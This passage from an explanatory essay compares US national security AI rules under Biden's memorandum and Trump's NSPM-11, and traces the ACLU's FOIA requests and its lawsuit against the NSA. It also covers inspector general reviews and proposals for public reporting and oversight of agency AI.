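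By contrast, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had argued in the speech Liang reports that clear rules would let agencies move faster, because "uncertainty breeds caution". If he was right, removing the rules before replacements were ready could slow cautious agencies down.

NSPM-11's accountability clause bars agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little where the surveillance is lawful, as the NSA's collection under Section 702 generally is. The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, mainly for security and reliability, but has no equivalent of the 2024 Framework's check for demographic disparities.

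The clause refers twice to protecting the privacy of "American citizens". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had signed the July 2024 letter, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), pointing out that constitutional rights and privacy protections also apply to noncitizens. Trump can't remove those protections by memorandum, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to carry it out consistently with applicable law. But an agency could read the wording as permission to do only the legal minimum for green card holders and visa applicants. The 2024 Framework had expressly covered uses that affected US persons or immigration decisions.

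EPIC also complained that Trump had provided no framework to replace Biden's. NSPM-11 itself contains none, but section 3(c) ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The policy should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

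This could bring the rules for national security AI closer to the civilian rules than Biden's were, since OMB would help write both. It could also produce very little, depending on what officials consider appropriate. Biden told officials to publish as much of the 2024 Framework as feasible, but section 3(c) has no similar instruction. Trump also ordered a classified annex by the same date, and Biden's NSM-25 had one too.

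It is unclear whether officials met either deadline. No news outlet seems to have reported the policy by early December 2026, but officials could have issued it without publishing it. Until a policy takes effect, AI in national security systems is subject only to NSPM-11's general commitments, existing law and any internal rules agencies have kept.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, takes a more favorable view. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change", since both presidents wanted humans in the chain of command to remain responsible for military AI. That's fair about command responsibility but less convincing about people whom an agency screens or watches, because Trump replaced detailed duties toward them with only general ones. Horowitz also doubts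 that people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability language.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. He focuses on the companies that supply the models. The AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. For Nguyen, the unresolved question is who decides what counts as lawful surveillance. He wants Congress to write the limits into law.

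### One facial recognition tool under three sets of rules

Suppose investigators at Homeland Security photograph a street protest where someone assaulted an officer. They run every face through software that searches a gallery of identity photos, then question the people it identifies.

In 2024, M-24-10 applied if the software ran on an ordinary unclassified network. The department had to presume that the tool affected rights, test it under realistic conditions, and find out whether it made more false matches for some groups than others. If a match contributed to an adverse decision, the person was entitled to notice, although investigators could delay it while the case was active. Investigators did not have to offer an opt-out in a criminal investigation, but travelers could decline airport face scans without losing their place in line, according to a White House fact sheet reported by The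 Washington Times (2024).

The 2024 Framework still presumed the same software to be high-impact when it was in a classified system, because law enforcement was using it inside the United States. The department had to do much the same testing, including the check for bias. It could not use the tool to track people solely because they had protested, or to guess their religion from their faces. But these rules gave a person questioned after a false match no right to notice or appeal. If the chief AI officer waived the bias check, the public would probably see only an increase in the number of waivers.

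The answer was less certain if an intelligence analyst ran the search on old footage. The biometric entry covered only real-time identification, and M-24-10's entry on face matching concerned law enforcement, so the agency would have had to decide whether the search met the general definition of high-impact AI.

Under NSPM-11, the department must make sure the classified tool is reliable and that nobody uses it for unlawful surveillance. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Software could meet that standard on average while misidentifying Black women far more often than white men. If the policy ordered in section 3(c) follows M-25-21 closely, the department would again have to write an impact assessment and monitor for violations of civil rights law. It still might not have to notify the person it had misidentified, because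 OMB removed the express notice requirement from the civilian rules in 2025, as the ACLU noted.

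## What has the public been able to learn about these systems?

Intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories of their AI, so outsiders have to request that information. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The ACLU made broad requests about national security AI in 2021 and 2024, and the second led to a lawsuit. Yet the clearest public finding about the NSA's AI is a three-paragraph summary in a routine report by the agency's inspector general.

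### The 2021 request

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, published its 750-page final report. The report helped prompt the ACLU's first request, according to Axios in *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI*. The commission wanted "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle" by 2025. It also recommended mandatory civil rights assessments, independent testing and ways for people to seek redress, but Toomey objected that the commission put immediate deployment ahead of strong safeguards.

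The ACLU's *FOIA Request Concerning Artificial Intelligence Systems*, dated March 26, 2021, went to nine agencies and offices, including the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and CBP. It covered ten categories of records created since January 2018. The ACLU defined AI to include any algorithm or statistical model that uses data to replace or aid human decisions. That definition would cover the Automated Targeting System even if people wrote all its rules.

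The ACLU asked for error rates, evidence of bias, legal analyses and vendors' marketing materials. It also asked for the rules on using AI to choose surveillance targets, nominate people for watchlists and select targets for lethal force.

In one item, on criminal and immigration investigations, the ACLU asked for any policy on leaving AI out of investigative records, or on treating its output as a "tip," a "lead" or information from a "confidential informant." If an agent recorded a software match as a tip, the defendant and the judge might never learn that software was involved. The ACLU had not shown that such policies existed.

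It is unclear how much the agencies released in response, but it did not settle the main questions. Three years later, Rather (2024) still wrote in *Request Under Freedom of Information Act Concerning the National Security Agency’s Use* that "little is known about the efficacy of the NSA's AI tools" or the safeguards on them.

### ACLU v. NSA

Shaiba Rather, then a fellow at the ACLU, sent that second request on March 7, 2024, to the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department's inspector general. It covered only the NSA's use of AI, and most of the documents it named were ones that officials had already mentioned in public:

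- an October 2022 review of the NSA's use of AI by the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department, with any responses to it;
- a roadmap for using AI in cyber operations, which Congress had ordered and which had to identify the AI systems already in use;
- another AI roadmap, a five-year plan and a 60-day study of generative AI, all of which NSA leaders had described in 2023.

Rather also asked for any assessment since January 2022 of what the NSA's AI meant for privacy, civil liberties or civil rights. Naming specific documents was sensible, because an agency can't easily deny having a study that its director has discussed with reporters.

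FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances. Seven weeks after the request, the NSA, ODNI, and the Defense Department's inspector general had not released anything. The NSA and ODNI had refused to speed up their processing. The inspector general had put the request in its expedited queue but warned that it might miss the deadline.

The ACLU sued in federal court in New York on April 25. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), which Toomey signed, argued that the agencies had broken the law by failing to search properly, release records promptly, expedite the request and waive fees. It asked the judge to order a thorough search and the immediate release of whatever the agencies found.

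These claims are about delay and do not challenge the exemptions in the AI rules. FOIA lets agencies withhold properly classified information, so the ACLU could win and still receive mostly blacked-out pages.

Rather and Toomey explained the suit in an article published the day they filed it. They wrote that, besides its intelligence work, the NSA used AI to look for cyber threats and "even monitor its own analysts as they do their jobs." The public knew little else about how the agency used AI.

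They also accused the government of breaking its own promises. In 2020, ODNI made transparency a core principle of its AI ethics framework for intelligence agencies. Withholding operational secrets would not necessarily violate that principle, but by April 2024 the agencies had not released even a redacted version of the studies the ACLU wanted.

The ACLU (2024) gave a more practical reason on its page about the case. Flawed NSA software could produce a bad tip, which the agency might pass to the FBI or Homeland Security, and someone could end up on a watchlist or under arrest. The ACLU did not cite an example of this happening.

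Six months before Biden issued his national security memorandum, Toomey said in FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* that he hoped it would adopt the transparency principles intelligence agencies had already endorsed. The accompanying rules required agencies to publish waiver totals but did not require them to publish an inventory of their AI.

### What has come out

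The ACLU still lists the case as ongoing, but last updated that page in May 2024. The latest public news seems to be a June 2025 report by the legal news service Mealey's, *Parties* (2025), on two suits seeking information about AI at the Defense Department and the NSA. The parties had told separate courts that they were negotiating over the requests or that agencies were already producing records. One of the suits is probably *ACLU v. NSA*, though the report does not name the ACLU. It is unclear which records the agencies have produced.

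At least one document the ACLU wanted is now available in some form. In April 2024 the ACLU told the court that no version of the inspectors general's review, the *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was public. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's page for the report now describes it as classified but offers a copy in the office's FOIA reading room, presumably with the sensitive parts removed. The office gives no posting date, so it is unclear whether the ACLU's suit led to the release.

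The Defense Department's inspector general began the review alone in August 2020, stopped, and announced it again a year later as a joint project with the NSA's inspector general. Rather wrote that the reasons were unclear.

The unclassified summary appears in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023). The inspectors general found that the NSA had taken steps to integrate AI into its signals intelligence work, the interception and analysis of communications and other signals, but needed to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and how it set and communicated rules for documenting AI tools. They also found that the Defense Department's AI center needed to improve its reports to Congress. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department.

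The summary is short, but the inventory problem matters because an agency cannot be sure it has tested every risky tool if it does not know which tools it has. Toomey mainly argues that the NSA was exempt from the civilian safeguards. The review suggests that in 2022 the agency would have had trouble applying them fully even if it had wanted to. The NSA may have fixed the problem since. The summary doesn't mention error rates, bias or the surveillance of Americans, so it is not evidence that the tools harmed anyone.

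The Defense Department also withheld 5,000 pages about its use of AI in a journalist's separate case, citing an exemption for critical infrastructure information. According to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024), a federal judge found that the department had not adequately explained why the exemption applied. The judge ruled for neither side and left both free to try again.

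### Why secrecy matters to Toomey's argument

Suppose NSA software attributes an intercepted call to the wrong person. An analyst passes the name to the FBI, and border officers start pulling that person aside for questioning. The traveler does not know that software misidentified a voice, so they cannot offer proof that they were somewhere else, and a lawyer would not know what to challenge. The secrecy also hurts the NSA, because the person best placed to spot the mistake never hears about it.

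Toomey discussed notice and redress in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions from October 2024. He accepted that the content and timing of a notice might depend on the context, but argued that people still need notice and redress in national security cases. An agency could, for example, withhold notice during an investigation and tell the person afterward. That might work for many travelers and visa applicants, though not for every intelligence target.

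Secrecy also makes it hard to tell which safeguards a system is supposed to have. In the same collection, Faiza Patel pointed out that the public did not know which programs came under OMB's rules and which under the separate national security rules. She also complained that the work of assessing and reducing risks would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors."

The rules have changed since then, but the national security exemption remains, and a traveler still cannot tell whether it covers a given screening tool.

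Ashley Deeks calls the combination of secret agencies and opaque software a "double black box." The outer box is the agency, whose work the public cannot see, and the inner box is the algorithm, whose reasoning even its users may not understand. In her own Just Security article, she added that a national security decision is even harder to judge when nobody can easily assess the AI recommendation behind it.

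Her idea implies that a security clearance opens only the outer box. A cleared investigator may learn that a model flagged someone, but not why or how often the model is wrong. Finding that out requires test results and people who can interpret them.

### Oversight behind closed doors

Defenders of the current system can reply that secret work still gets scrutiny. Inspectors general can read classified files, congressional committees receive classified briefings, and the surveillance court and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board conduct their own reviews.

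The joint review of the NSA is good evidence for this reply. Cleared investigators examined the agency's use of AI, found weaknesses and recommended changes. The NSA Office of the Inspector General also reported that the agency had cooperated fully and withheld no records from it.

Inspectors general find violations as well as poor paperwork. *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes a report in which an inspector general found that NSA staff had searched intelligence data using terms the agency's general counsel had not approved. The government released the report but blacked out the number of improper searches.

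An agency may leave a problem unfixed even after a review finds it. In 2023, the NSA inspector general's list of unfinished recommendations went back to March 2011. The published list gives dates and code numbers but does not describe the problems.

Patel was also skeptical of internal watchdogs. She wrote in Just Security that Homeland Security's civil rights and privacy offices had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' weak powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. She suggested that agencies assign some of their AI specialists to oversight, which would help with the inner box.

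In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Toomey and Patel proposed a watchdog outside the agencies, with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model. But in January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without the quorum it needs to open new investigations.

Trump also fired the Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, that month. Storch had been the NSA's inspector general when the two offices issued their joint review, and moved to the Defense Department in December 2022. Two and a half years later, the NSA still had only an acting inspector general, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2024 to 31 March 2025* (2025). The NSA office was still completing reviews.

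Congress may not see enough either. On June 4, 2026, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, addressed a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In his written testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), he warned that government secrecy prevents both the public and lawmakers from knowing when generative AI makes mistakes. If he is right, the case for relying on closed-door oversight is much weaker, because that case depends on lawmakers being able to see what the public cannot.

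Guariglia blamed excessive classification and overbroad protection of vendors' commercial information. When an agency buys a model, it may be unable to show the training data even to an auditor with a clearance. He urged Congress to demand more information from the administration and to pass a law governing classified information, which the executive branch now largely controls. In making that case, he did not cite any AI record that a committee had sought and failed to get.

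### What agencies could publish

An agency can publish its rules and overall figures without revealing how it conducts an operation. For example, the NSA could say whether an analyst must check a voice match before acting on it, without saying whose voices it is looking for. It could also report how many high-impact tools it has, how many it has tested and how many waivers it has granted.

The government already releases figures about some of its most sensitive surveillance. It publishes the number of Section 702 targets, and POGO cites official data showing that improper searches rose 7.7 percent in one reporting period in 2022. Publishing a count of AI waivers seems no more dangerous.

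Other information deserves more protection. A target's name, a search term or the score that triggers an alert could help someone avoid surveillance.

Test results are harder to disclose safely. If an agency published how badly its face-matching software performed in poor light or at long range, the public could judge the tool better, but the details could also help someone evade it. The agency could instead publish whether the tool passed its tests and whether it made more mistakes for some groups than others, and let reviewers with security clearances see the rest. The inspectors general did something similar when they disclosed the NSA's inventory problem without naming any of the agency's tools.

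Overall figures also have limits, because a total of ten waivers could cover minor paperwork delays or ten untested watchlisting models. Even a detailed public report would not help a traveler who does not know that software flagged them, so Toomey also wants individual notice and redress.
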